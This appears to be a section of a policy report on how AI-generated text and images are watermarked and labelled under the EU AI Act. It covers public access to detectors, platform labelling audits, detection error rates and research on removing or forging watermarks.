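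All three can reduce the choice of words available to a watermark. If "grey" has a probability of 70% and "overcast" 30%, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises "grey" to about 84%. This lowers the share of SynthID-Text tournament matches between two different words from 42% to 26%. A detector would need roughly two and a half times as much text of this kind to reach the same level of confidence. With top-k set to 1, the model always writes "grey", so the watermark disappears.

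This cannot be the whole explanation for Anthropic's exception, because the exception also covers higher temperatures, which leave more choice. The cause may be how Anthropic added the watermark to the older models. Either way, a company that runs its app on Sonnet 4.5 at a low temperature may be selling text without a detectable mark, and the company itself has the duty to mark that app's output. It can avoid the problem by returning to the default settings or moving to a newer model.

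### Does the watermark spoil the writing?

The reaction was much stronger than any Google had faced. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of users cancelling subscriptions. A tool that supposedly removed the watermark received more than 10,000 stars (user endorsements) on the software platform GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

The strictest version of the objection about quality appeared in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), which argued that a writing tool must not give up even "an iota of clarity" to embed hidden clues about where a text came from. On this view, even a small average loss of quality would be unacceptable, because the user never agreed to any loss.

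Anthropic replied that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, and compared it to a game of Monopoly in which players use the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves are just as random, but someone who knows pi can later recognise the sequence. This is a good answer to the idea that the watermark replaces the best word with a worse one, because without a watermark Claude would also have picked between "grey" and "overcast" by chance, and would sometimes have picked the less apt word.

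The answer assumes that Claude uses a configuration that leaves the probabilities unchanged on average, as Anthropic's description implies. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but the only detailed evidence it cites is Google's. Independent tests of the open-source version found no measurable effect on prose and a small loss in code on one of two models.

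Kalina Bontcheva and Dino Pedreschi, who helped write the Code, defended watermarking too. Bontcheva told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the Code has a threshold of 200 tokens (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Pedreschi agreed, and a Commission spokesperson also rejected the idea that the rules make AI output worse.

Bontcheva's reply doesn't fit the Claude case very well. The Code justifies the threshold by how reliably a detector can find the watermark, not by the quality of the text. A watermark that leaves the probabilities unchanged should not harm short texts any more than long ones. Even if it did, the threshold would not protect Claude's users, because Anthropic watermarks all text from supported models. A chatbot that displays its answer word by word cannot easily exempt short answers, since watermarking has to start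 before the answer's length is known.

### Tracking, removal and honest users

Some users suspected that the watermark secretly identifies them. Anthropic denies this, saying that neither the watermark nor its key contains information about a user, organisation or chat. The published version of SynthID-Text carries no message. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could still identify customers by giving each one a different key and checking which key matches a text. Other text watermarks can carry an account number directly. Anthropic could therefore build a watermark that identifies users, though it says it has not.

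Signed metadata poses a more concrete privacy risk because it can contain names. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports transparency rules for AI. A documentary filmmaker records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to give it to reporters anonymously. Her C2PA-enabled production software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, so the footage's metadata could identify her. The risk arises because the software records more information than an AI mark needs.

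Some users also complained that the watermark was useless because it was easy to remove, while others complained that nobody could escape it. Nemecek and colleagues consider these claims contradictory and find that research supports neither. Still, both complaints can be partly right about different people. A student who wants to deceive a teacher will paraphrase the essay to remove the watermark, while an office worker who doesn't know about it will leave it in every report.

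The main worry for honest users is that the watermark does not distinguish text Claude wrote from text it only helped with. Axios warned that communications teams could put an AI signature on a press release that people wrote and Claude only cleaned up, translated or formatted. Anthropic expects simple proofreading to leave too little of a watermark to detect, but it does mark translations, which the final Guidelines exempt.

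CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, considers it reasonable at this scale not to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it contributed to. This fits the technology, since the detector only picks up a pattern in the words. But Masnick argues that a mark which only indicates that somebody used AI groups non-native speakers and disabled people who need writing help with people who use AI to deceive.

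### What outsiders cannot check

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the real failure in August was that nobody outside Anthropic could test either side's claims. They distinguish a published method from the system a company runs. Anyone can download SynthID-Text and measure its effect on an open-weight model, but those tests do not show which configuration Claude uses, how strong its watermark is or whether it switches off when there are few plausible next words.

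They sort the disputed claims by what it would take to settle them.

| Claim about Claude's watermark | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| It adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Tests that anyone can run |
| It does not make the text worse | Outputs from Claude with and without the watermark |
| It survives light editing but not a full rewrite | Tests against Anthropic's own detector |
| It cannot be traced to a customer | An independent audit of the keys |

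Outsiders have been able to check only the first of these on Claude itself, and their findings so far support Anthropic. Nemecek and colleagues believe no outside experiment could settle the last one, which may be slightly too pessimistic. Answers that share a key tend to become more alike, so someone with many accounts might be able to detect separate keys by comparing large numbers of answers. But finding no difference would not prove that Anthropic uses a single key for everyone, so an audit would still be better evidence.

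Nemecek and colleagues ask companies to release matched outputs, generated with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports a score instead of only a yes or no. They also ask companies to publish the watermark's configuration, including any entropy threshold below which the watermark switches off and the share of each type of content that falls below it. They argue that neither request would burden companies much, and that publishing the configuration would not help people remove watermarks, because they can already do so by paraphrasing.

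Their other three proposals need more than one company:

- accredited auditors who can inspect how a provider manages its keys, along with published error rates and a way to dispute a detector's result that does not depend on the provider alone
- a shared test protocol that reports results by language and type of content
- a common interface for submitting a text to every provider's detector

One route to such standards is Article 50(7), which allows the Commission to adopt common rules if it finds a code of practice inadequate. The Commission seems unlikely to do so soon, because it approved the Code only in July 2026.

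The case for releasing more information is strong, but the assurance about tracking is "unverifiable" only for the public. The AI Office could check it by using its investigative powers to inspect the keys, without waiting for a new profession of auditors. Users would benefit only if the office published its findings.

OpenAI's opt-in for API customers, which came a month after Nemecek and colleagues wrote, may already meet part of their first demand. A researcher can send the same prompts to the same model with the watermark on and off and compare the answers. This would test the quality of a commercial model's watermarked text without relying on outputs the company had selected. It would not test ChatGPT itself, whose settings may differ, or show how well the detector works. OpenAI is giving researchers first access to the detector.

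## Who can check for a mark, and does the result reach the public?

Anyone can now check a picture or a recording for the marks of several large providers, but the public still has no tool for finding Anthropic's or OpenAI's watermark in text. The Code requires signatories to open most detectors to everyone but makes an exception for text.

### What the Code requires of a detector

Under the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues expect each signatory to offer a detector for every marking technique it uses. It can release software, run an online service, or publish a specification from which others can build a detector. It can also rely on someone else's detector, such as one from the developer of the underlying model.

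The general public must be able to use a system's detector if they might see the system's output. A provider may limit access to the detector when only a small group will see the output and safeguards stop the output from spreading, as with some professional software.

Detection has to be free, with one exception. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users and a detector that is expensive to run may charge a reasonable fee to someone who submits an unusually large number of items. It may never charge or limit authorities, the police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions, civil society groups or trusted flaggers, which are organisations whose reports of illegal content must be given priority by online platforms.

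The privacy rules matter to a journalist who wants to check a leaked recording without leaving a copy of it with an AI company. The provider must delete the recording as soon as the check ends. It may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage providers to design detectors that need only a derivative of the file that nobody could use to work out what the recording contains.

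Users can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result. The copy must include a hash of the submitted file, the time and the identity of the detector, so a newspaper can later prove which file it checked and what the result was. The result must also show, where feasible, whether the detector found metadata, a watermark or something else. A picture editor needs to know this because metadata and watermarks fail in different ways.

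A provider may replace its detector only with one that performs at least as well and still recognises older marks. If the provider goes out of business, it has to hand the detector to the market surveillance authorities. The authorities could still check old pictures, but the Code does not require anyone to keep the detector available to the public.

### Why text detectors may stay closed

Signatories may restrict detectors for free-form text because these detectors are less reliable and may give misleading results. At the 1% false-positive rate that OpenAI aimed for in its tests, a teacher who checked 1,000 unmarked essays should expect about ten false reports, and might treat each one as proof of cheating.

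Openness also creates a security risk. Someone with unlimited access to a detector can keep rewording a text and checking it until the watermark is no longer detectable. The Code directs signatories to protect access where uncontrolled use could compromise their marks, and encourages them to limit the number of requests.

Verified experts with a legitimate need must still get access. The Code's list of such experts largely matches the groups that never have to pay. The restriction is temporary but has no end date. It lasts until more reliable detectors become the state of the art, and the Code does not define how reliable they must be. Since paraphrasing defeats every text watermark now in commercial use, the restriction could last for years.

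Restricting access to the detector also puts people accused of using AI at a disadvantage. A university can apply for access as an educational institution, but a student whose essay it has flagged cannot check the essay independently. A signed copy of the result would show the student what the university checked and when, but not whether the detector was right.

The restriction is also hard to reconcile with the European Commission's reading of Article 50(5), in which people receive the required information when they open the detector. Readers who aren't allowed to open it never receive it. The best defence of the restriction is that Article 50(2) requires quality only as far as technically feasible, and that a public detector with frequent errors would misinform people.

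### Which detectors exist

Google has the broadest public detector. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes SynthID Detector, a portal that the company first tested with journalists and then opened to everyone. Simons (2026) explained in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that before the portal opened in October 2026, most people had to check a file by uploading it to Google's Gemini chatbot or to OpenAI's website. Gemini, Google Search and the Chrome browser still offer their own checks.

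OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the company's public tool, which checks for both Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks. The table's entries for Meta and TikTok come from a comparison by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. EBU (2026) covers tools released up to the summer.

| Detector | What it checks | Who may use it |
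|---|---|---|
| Google, SynthID Detector | Images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao | Anyone who signs in |
| OpenAI, Verify | Images and audio from OpenAI | Anyone; developers can connect their own software |
| OpenAI, text detector | Text with OpenAI's watermark | Researchers first |
| Anthropic, Claude Content Checker | Files with Content Credentials issued by Claude | Anyone |
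| Anthropic, text detector | Text with Claude's watermark | Approved organisations |
| Meta's detector | Images, video and audio from Meta's tools | Anyone |
| TikTok's detector | Images and video from TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance apps | Anyone, as a preview |

Anthropic's text detector is in private preview. Anthropic says the kinds of organisations listed in the Code can apply for access, as can selected companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act. OpenAI also limits access, which it says starts with researchers. The Code's list also includes regulators, the media and fact-checkers, so OpenAI has to admit them too to keep its commitment as a signatory. Google's portal accepts 20 file formats, all for images, video or audio, so people cannot use it to check text from Gemini.

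Rijo reports that Google's portal has daily limits, bans bulk checking by software and keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours, although it deletes the upload itself. The Code requires that newspapers and fact-checkers be able to check as many items as they like, so Google would have to offer such users another means of access. The Code allows Google to keep the signature for 24 hours only if Google needs it for a permitted purpose, such as preventing abuse.

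Public access also doesn't guarantee that a detector works well. In July, a Reuters analysis described by EBU found that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own AI images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) likewise called the tool a research demo.

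In the widest survey of detectors so far, from August 2026, the news site Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 providers with large audiences, including Google, Microsoft, Midjourney, the voice company ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. In 243 tests of the detectors that existed, only one detector correctly identified every image made by its own company's AI tool.

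Indicator said the absence of the seven detectors seemed to violate current legal obligations. This was more likely to be true in California than in the EU, where the transition period for older systems was still running. The survey also predates Google's public portal. It can therefore serve as a baseline for measuring progress, but not as a count of providers now breaking EU law.

### One picture, many detectors

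The picture editor with the screenshot of the flooded railway station does not know which company's generator made it, and has to guess whose detector to use. The industry body IPTC (2026) made the same point about the Code in June, saying that for now, anyone who wants to find a watermark has to check each system in turn.

The problem remains even when companies use the same model. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model and each watermark its output with their own key. Someone who finds a suspicious post would have to consult a hundred detectors. Every company might be complying with the duty to mark, yet the public would have no usable way to recognise the content.

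Trying every detector also adds up their errors. Suppose each of 100 detectors wrongly reports a mark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports a mark in a genuine photograph is

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\%$$

If an editor checked an unmarked file with 100 independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 63%. A tool that runs every provider's detector at once would save the editor time, but each detector would need a much stricter threshold than if it were used alone.

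### How providers are supposed to connect their detectors

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, and the final Code lets each of them choose a solution from a list. The March draft would have required them to build one common system, which Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes as a shared interface that people could run on their own computers, along with a directory of public watermarks and detector addresses.

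One option is for all detectors to accept queries and return results in the same standard form. A fact-checker's software could then send the station picture to several providers and combine the results. OpenAI took a step towards this on 31 July 2026, when it began letting developers connect their software to its detector. But the tool is not designed to detect other companies' content, and its interface is not an industry standard. Google's portal is unsuitable because Google bans bulk checks.

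Another option is a public signpost, a mark in the content that anyone can read and that identifies the right detector. The editor's software would then consult only that detector, which also keeps errors from adding up across detectors. The signpost must itself be a watermark to survive a screenshot. Forging one would achieve little, because the detector it points to would find nothing. Removing one is a bigger concern, because the main watermark would remain but nobody would know which detector to use. In text, the two watermarks would also have to share the same limited choice of words. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not mention a signpost in their descriptions of their marks.

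Signatories can also set up a shared detector, run by a consortium that any other signatory may join, including small companies. SynthID Detector is the closest example so far. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners. The detector covers three of them besides Google, and Google has announced support for Apple. But Google runs the service, and a company has to adopt Google's watermark to be included. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, so the detector does not cover its images. Google would have to open the service further to meet the Code's description of a consortium, or argue that it achieves comparable results, which the Code also permits.

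Because providers can choose their method, the picture editor may still need software that understands several. If Google offers a shared detector, OpenAI a query method and Meta a signpost, all three may meet the deadline. The Code partly addresses this. Shared detectors must work with other detectors, and tools that use the query method should read a signpost first where one exists. The Code does not bind providers that have not signed it, such as Midjourney, although Article 50(2) also requires their marks to be interoperable as far as this is feasible.

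Joint work has only just begun. The European Commission planned taskforces for signatories to share practices, and a company blog, Timewell (2026), reports that these started in September. By early December, with less than two months left, providers had connected detectors mainly by adopting the same watermark from Google, and most of the harder work of connecting different watermarks remained.

### A marked picture on a social network

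Most people will never open a detector, so they will learn that the station picture is AI-generated only if the social network where they see it tells them. Even if the person who made the picture uploads the original file with its signed metadata intact, the network has to read the metadata before its own processing removes it, recognise the AI declaration, and decide to show a label, which viewers then have to notice.

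A platform may fail to read a mark, or may read it without showing the result to the public. According to IPTC, Meta declares the AI origin of its AI-generated images in an older metadata field, not in a C2PA record. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they do not check that field. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

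Indicator has measured how often platforms label AI-generated content. For its first audit, published in October 2025, it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

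Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of Indicator's posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved since October. Whether a label appeared depended on the tool that made the file, the device used to upload it and the platform.

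These audits are good evidence that labelling was unreliable, because the testers knew that every item was AI-generated and the platforms had all promised to label such content. They are less useful for explaining why, because they counted labels rather than surviving metadata. A missing label could mean that the generator added no mark, that the platform deleted or ignored the mark, or that the platform read it but showed no label. The mix of generators may also have differed between the two audits, which makes small changes in the results hard to interpret. Both audits took place before the marking duty began. More files should carry marks since then, but that will not improve labelling on platforms that do not read them.

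Checking for watermarks would help with files that have lost their metadata. YouTube, which Google owns, could in principle check every upload for SynthID. A network that Google does not own cannot use the public portal for this because of the ban on bulk checks, so it would need an agreement with Google. The Code encourages signatories to make their detectors available within platforms but does not require it.

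### What EU law asks of platforms

Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires platforms to preserve or display the marks on other people's content, so the firmest rules are in the Digital Services Act. It requires very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess the systemic risks their services create and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

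Article 35 of that law lists measures such a platform might take. One is to mark deepfakes prominently and give users an easy way to indicate such content themselves. The measures are optional, so a platform can argue that others deal with the risk better. This one also covers only deepfakes, so an AI-generated picture of an imaginary landscape may carry a compulsory mark that no platform has to check for.

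The two laws nevertheless support each other. Recital 136 of the AI Act says that marking by providers is meant to help large platforms meet their duties under the Digital Services Act. Once most generators mark their output, a platform will find it harder to argue that it cannot recognise deepfakes. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, could use this against a platform that ignores the marks. But it would have to bring a case about systemic risk rather than simply check whether a particular picture had a label.

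David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its March results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Brendan Quinn of IPTC blamed a lack of will rather than a lack of technical talent. Parsons expected more platforms to start displaying labels within months. The modest improvement between the audits gives some support to that view, but timing does not easily explain Instagram's result, since Meta announced its approach to labelling in February 2024.

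### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels affect readers, though not always as lawmakers intend. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline as false had an effect about three times as large.

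Participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision, rather than simply equating AI with falsehood. An automatic label based on a machine-readable mark could easily give that impression wrongly, because marks also appear on work to which AI contributed only a little. If a charity used AI to remove a passer-by from a genuine photograph, for example, viewers might doubt the whole picture.

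Platforms that earn money from engagement may have a reason not to display the marks they find. Uuk summarises a POLITICO article in which Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge pointed to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated.

Labeling some fakes may make unlabeled ones more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed 5,271 people news headlines, with warnings on some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But participants rated headlines without a warning as more accurate than a control group did, apparently because they took the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline.

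Some extra trust in unlabelled content is reasonable, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose one picture in five on a social network is AI-generated, and the network labels a third of those and no genuine photographs. The chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated is then

$$\frac{0.2\times\frac{2}{3}}{0.2\times\frac{2}{3}+0.8}\approx 14\%$$

compared with 20% if there were no labels at all. A network that labelled two thirds, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did in March, would reduce it to about 8%. The danger is that viewers assume the labels are complete and treat the chance as zero. For deliberate fakes, even the modest reduction may be illusory, because people who want to deceive can choose generators that add no marks.

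The evidence that AI marks would have this effect is indirect, because Pennycook and colleagues tested fact-checkers' warnings on disputed headlines rather than notices about how a picture was made. In their second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing, and the effect disappeared when some true headlines were labelled as verified. Content Credentials from cameras might similarly counter the effect for photographs, if platforms displayed them and people had good reason to trust them.

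### Is a mark that only machines can read any use to the public?

Critics can argue that the marking duty produces a huge number of marks that almost nobody checks. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and in October it reported about a million verification requests a day, according to Rijo. At that rate, checking each of those items once would take around 270 years. Hof also objects that even a reader who wants to check may not know whom to ask.

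One reply is that platforms and journalists, rather than individual readers, are the most important users of the marks. A visible label depends on the honesty of whoever publishes the content, and anyone can crop it out. A machine-readable mark lets a platform recognise the content automatically and inform everyone who sees it. Ashley Casovan of the privacy association IAPP, also quoted in Uuk's summary, described the change as a move from an educated guess to a verified symbol. Even without platforms, one check by journalists or fact-checkers may inform thousands of readers.

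The reply to the critics is convincing about what marks make possible, and the audits show that platforms can act on them. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled two thirds of the test items, which they could hardly have done by guessing. But the reply relies on platforms acting on the marks, which EU law requires of them only indirectly and which may reduce engagement. The critics were right about Instagram in March, where a viewer would have seen no label on about six out of seven AI-generated images.

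## How far can a mark, or its absence, be trusted?

A teacher or journalist who finds a mark can usually conclude only that AI was involved in making the item. How reliable that conclusion is depends on the detector's error rates and on how common marked content is. A mark usually doesn't establish that AI was the author or that the source it names is the true one, and the absence of a mark usually doesn't establish that a person made the item.

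### A polished essay and an unmarked picture

When a chatbot only lightly polishes a person's text, it may leave too little of a watermark to detect. As a rough calculation, suppose a student asks a chatbot to polish a 1,000-token essay, and the chatbot uses a green-list watermark that makes 80% of its tokens green, compared with 50% of the student's. If the chatbot replaces 50 tokens, the essay has about 15 more green tokens than chance would produce, and the z-score is about 0.9. If it replaces 300, the excess is 90 and the z-score is 5.7. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% reports a watermark once the z-score passes 2.3, which takes a little over 120 replaced tokens.

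A positive result on the heavily polished essay is correct, because a model chose many of the words. But the student wrote most of it and supplied the argument, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI was the author. Anthropic also warns that people may have changed or excerpted marked content after Claude processed it.

The mark may also point to the wrong source. If the student had drafted the essay with ChatGPT and then had Claude rewrite it, Anthropic's detector might find Claude's watermark while OpenAI's found nothing, so the mark would identify only the last system used. Nemecek and colleagues consider how to check text that has passed through several companies' models an open question. Even if only one system was involved, the mark does not identify a person. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) point out in *Watermarking* that a positive result does not establish who submitted,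 edited or endorsed a text.

The absence of a mark is weaker evidence than its presence. Suppose somebody makes a picture of a flooded railway station with an open-weight generator and skips the watermarking step. Every company's detector will correctly find no mark, but an editor who concludes that the picture is a genuine photograph will be wrong. More accurate detectors would not help, because the picture contains no mark to find.

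Google's detector should find the watermark in almost every picture that comes straight from a Google generator. If it finds none, that is good evidence that the picture didn't come straight from one, but the picture could still have come from another generator.

For unmarked content, the editor can only fall back on forensic detection, which has a mathematical limit. Delbianco and colleagues cite a bound on the probability that a detector gives a random AI-generated text a higher score than a random human one:

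$$\text{AUROC}\leq\frac{1}{2}+d-\frac{d^2}{2}$$

Here $d$ measures how much human and AI-generated text differ statistically, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At $d=0.2$, even the best possible detector, given one text of each kind, can tell which is AI-generated only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As generators get better at imitating human writing, $d$ becomes smaller. A watermark avoids this problem by deliberately adding a difference, but it can be detected only if the provider has applied one.

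### What 48 flagged essays mean

Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 carry a watermark. The detector finds 39% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, as in the independent test of SynthID-Text on passages of 200 tokens. It flags 39 of the 100 marked essays and 9 of the 900 unmarked ones. Of the 48 flagged essays, 9 (19%) carry no watermark. The detector misses 61 marked essays.

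If a share $\pi$ of the essays carries a watermark, the detector's true-positive rate is $t$ and its false-positive rate is $f$, the chance that a flagged essay really carries one is

$$P(\text{marked}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this formula with the same detector throughout. The figures are averages.

| Marked essays per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Marked essays missed |
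|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 195 | 5 | 2.5% | 305 |
| 100 | 39 | 9 | 19% | 61 |
| 50 | 19.5 | 9.5 | 33% | 30.5 |
| 25 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 50% | 15.2 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 72% | 6.1 |

In a class where only one essay in a hundred carries a watermark, nearly three quarters of the essays the detector flags have no watermark. The teacher cannot tell this from the detector's result and would have to estimate how common watermarked essays are.

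When marked essays are rare, reducing false positives helps more than finding more of them. If 10 essays in 1,000 are marked and a detector finds 80% of them at the same false-positive rate, 55% of its flags would still be wrong. If it finds only 39% but has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, 2.5% of its flags would be wrong. A provider cannot freely choose that combination, because a stricter threshold also misses more marked texts unless they are longer. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that routine checks on hundreds or thousands of pieces of student work require a very low false-positive rate.

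Repeated checks make a false report against an honest student more likely. If a detector wrongly reports a mark in 1% of unmarked essays and its errors are independent, a student who hands in 20 unmarked essays has an 18% chance of at least one false report. A university that acts on any single positive result therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one that looks for a pattern of positive results.

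The teacher learns little from a negative result. In the original example, 61 of the 952 essays that the detector doesn't flag carry a watermark, so a negative result lowers the chance that an essay is marked only from 10% to 6.4%.

These figures also count only errors in detecting the watermark. Some of the 39 correctly flagged essays may be by students who wrote their own work and had a chatbot translate it. The teacher may have allowed this, so the number of unfair accusations could be higher than nine.

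### Why no watermark is completely secure

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a "strong" watermark is impossible. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without substantially reducing the content's quality. A weak watermark has to survive only a defined set of changes, such as replacing a limited number of words.

The proof makes two assumptions about the attacker:

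- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and a long series of such changes can lead to any other good answer.

Under these conditions, an attacker can turn almost any marked output into an unmarked one of at least equal quality, without the secret key or any knowledge of the watermarking method. If the false-positive rate is low, only a small share of all good answers can match a given key. After enough changes, the answer no longer depends on the original output, so it matches the key only about as often as an unrelated text would.

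The new answer doesn't have to keep the original's meaning. For a student who wants to cheat, a different essay that earns the same grade is just as useful. The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but then the model can't embed a watermark either, because it has no other good answer to choose.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the approach on three text watermarks. It lowered the green-list method's average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6, below any usual detection threshold. GPT-4 rated the successfully altered texts only slightly worse than the originals.

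Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions in practice in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. They altered texts step by step, in some cases 1,000 times, and then used language models to identify which of two starting texts each result came from. The models eventually identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts had not become independent of their starting points. Automated judges of quality were also unreliable, and the best one reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 77% against human ratings. The attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but the rate fell to about 10% after people checked whether the texts had kept their quality.

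This is good evidence that the theorem describes an idealised attacker, but it doesn't show that watermarks are hard to remove. A text can remain recognisably related to its original and still lose its watermark, as 26% of the test texts did. That figure averages several kinds of attack, and a real attacker could choose the most effective one. Two of the three watermarks tested were designed to resist paraphrasing, unlike the one Google and Anthropic use. Quality judges have probably improved since 2025, which makes the first assumption more realistic.

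Watermarks can still offer weaker guarantees. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati and Venturi, 2025) models a watermark as a string of symbols, each with $q$ possible values. It proves that no such scheme can reliably detect tampering once an attacker may change more than a share $1-1/q$ of the symbols, which is half for ordinary bits. It also constructs schemes that work at every lower rate, so the limit is exact. The limit applies to the encoded symbols, however, and changing a few words or pixels may change many of those.

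A weak watermark is still useful because most people never try to remove it. Zhang and colleagues say it can help keep AI output out of training data, trace exact copies, and make misinformation or cheating harder. A social network could recognise millions of ordinary AI pictures even if a determined forger could always remove the watermark. The theorem also does not mean that providers breach Article 50(2), since the Act requires robustness only as far as technically feasible.

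### Forged and contradictory marks

Someone may also want to forge a mark. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* describes attackers who imitate a company's watermark so that its model appears to have produced hateful or false text. A forged mark could also discredit a genuine photograph by making it look AI-generated.

A robust watermark makes one simple form of misattribution easier. If a chatbot gives correct advice about a medicine and somebody changes the dose, most of the watermark survives, as it is designed to. The detector then correctly finds the company's mark in advice that the company's chatbot never gave. Signed metadata would expose the change, but it is much easier to lose than a watermark.

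A provider cannot safely give the public a detector that uses its secret key, because anyone who extracted the key could forge the mark. Nemecek and colleagues mention text watermarks that avoid this by using a private key for marking and a public key for checking. No provider whose text watermark is in use has announced such a scheme.

A file's signed metadata and its watermark may also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* presents images whose metadata attributes them to a human author while a watermark in the pixels marks them as AI-generated. Each check passes on its own, and ordinary editing software can produce such a file without anyone breaking a signature. An editor who checks only the metadata will wrongly conclude that a person made the image.

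The paper's remedy is to check the metadata and watermark together. In a test on 3,500 images, this sorted every image correctly into one of four combinations of the two, including after realistic alterations. That shows software can reliably find contradictions between them, but a person still has to decide which to believe. The table gives suggested readings of the possible results.

| Signed metadata | Watermark | Reasonable conclusion |
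|---|---|---|
| Declares AI | Found | AI was almost certainly involved |
| Declares AI | Not found | AI was probably involved, and the watermark is missing or damaged |
| Declares a camera or human author | Found | The two conflict, so somebody should investigate |
| Declares a camera or human author | Not found | The claim is as credible as the signer |
| None | Found | AI was probably involved |
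| None | Not found | The origin is unknown |

A conflict can arise without fraud. For example, a photographer may use an AI tool to extend the edges of a real picture, which leaves an AI watermark on a largely genuine photograph. If the picture has no such history, a watermark with a very low false-positive rate is usually better evidence than a statement by someone who had a reason to lie.

### Differences between languages and writers

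Error rates also vary between groups of people, as Nemecek and colleagues warned in *Who Gets Flagged?* Under the same rules on permitted AI help, essays by non-native English speakers carried stronger watermark signals than those by native speakers, because the models made more changes to them. In the earlier example, if a model replaced 50 tokens in one student's essay and 150 in another's, z would be about 0.9 for the first and 2.8 for the second. A detector with a threshold of 2.3 would flag only the second essay, although both students followed the rules.

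A separate threshold for each group could make the rates more equal, but the detector would need to know the writer's linguistic background. Nemecek and colleagues note that this creates a privacy problem. A teacher could avoid that problem by not treating a watermark as proof of misconduct where the rules allow AI editing.

The most detailed evidence on differences between languages comes from *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026). It tested six text watermarks on three open-weight models in eleven languages, using about 200,000 pairs of marked and unmarked texts of up to 200 tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text was almost perfectly detectable in every language when the text came from base models, which only continue a text. Results were less even for versions trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are.

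| Instruction-following model | Marked texts found, average of 11 languages | In the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 79% |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 91% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60% | 42% |

The share of wrong flags in the essay example therefore depends on SynthID-Text's detection rate. At a rate of 94%, the teacher's detector would flag 94 marked essays and 9 unmarked ones, so 9% of the flags would be wrong instead of 39%. But the watermark in this test may have been stronger than in the English one. On text from the base models, SynthID-Text was one of the two watermarks that changed the output most by all three automated measures, whereas the English test found no measurable effect on prose.

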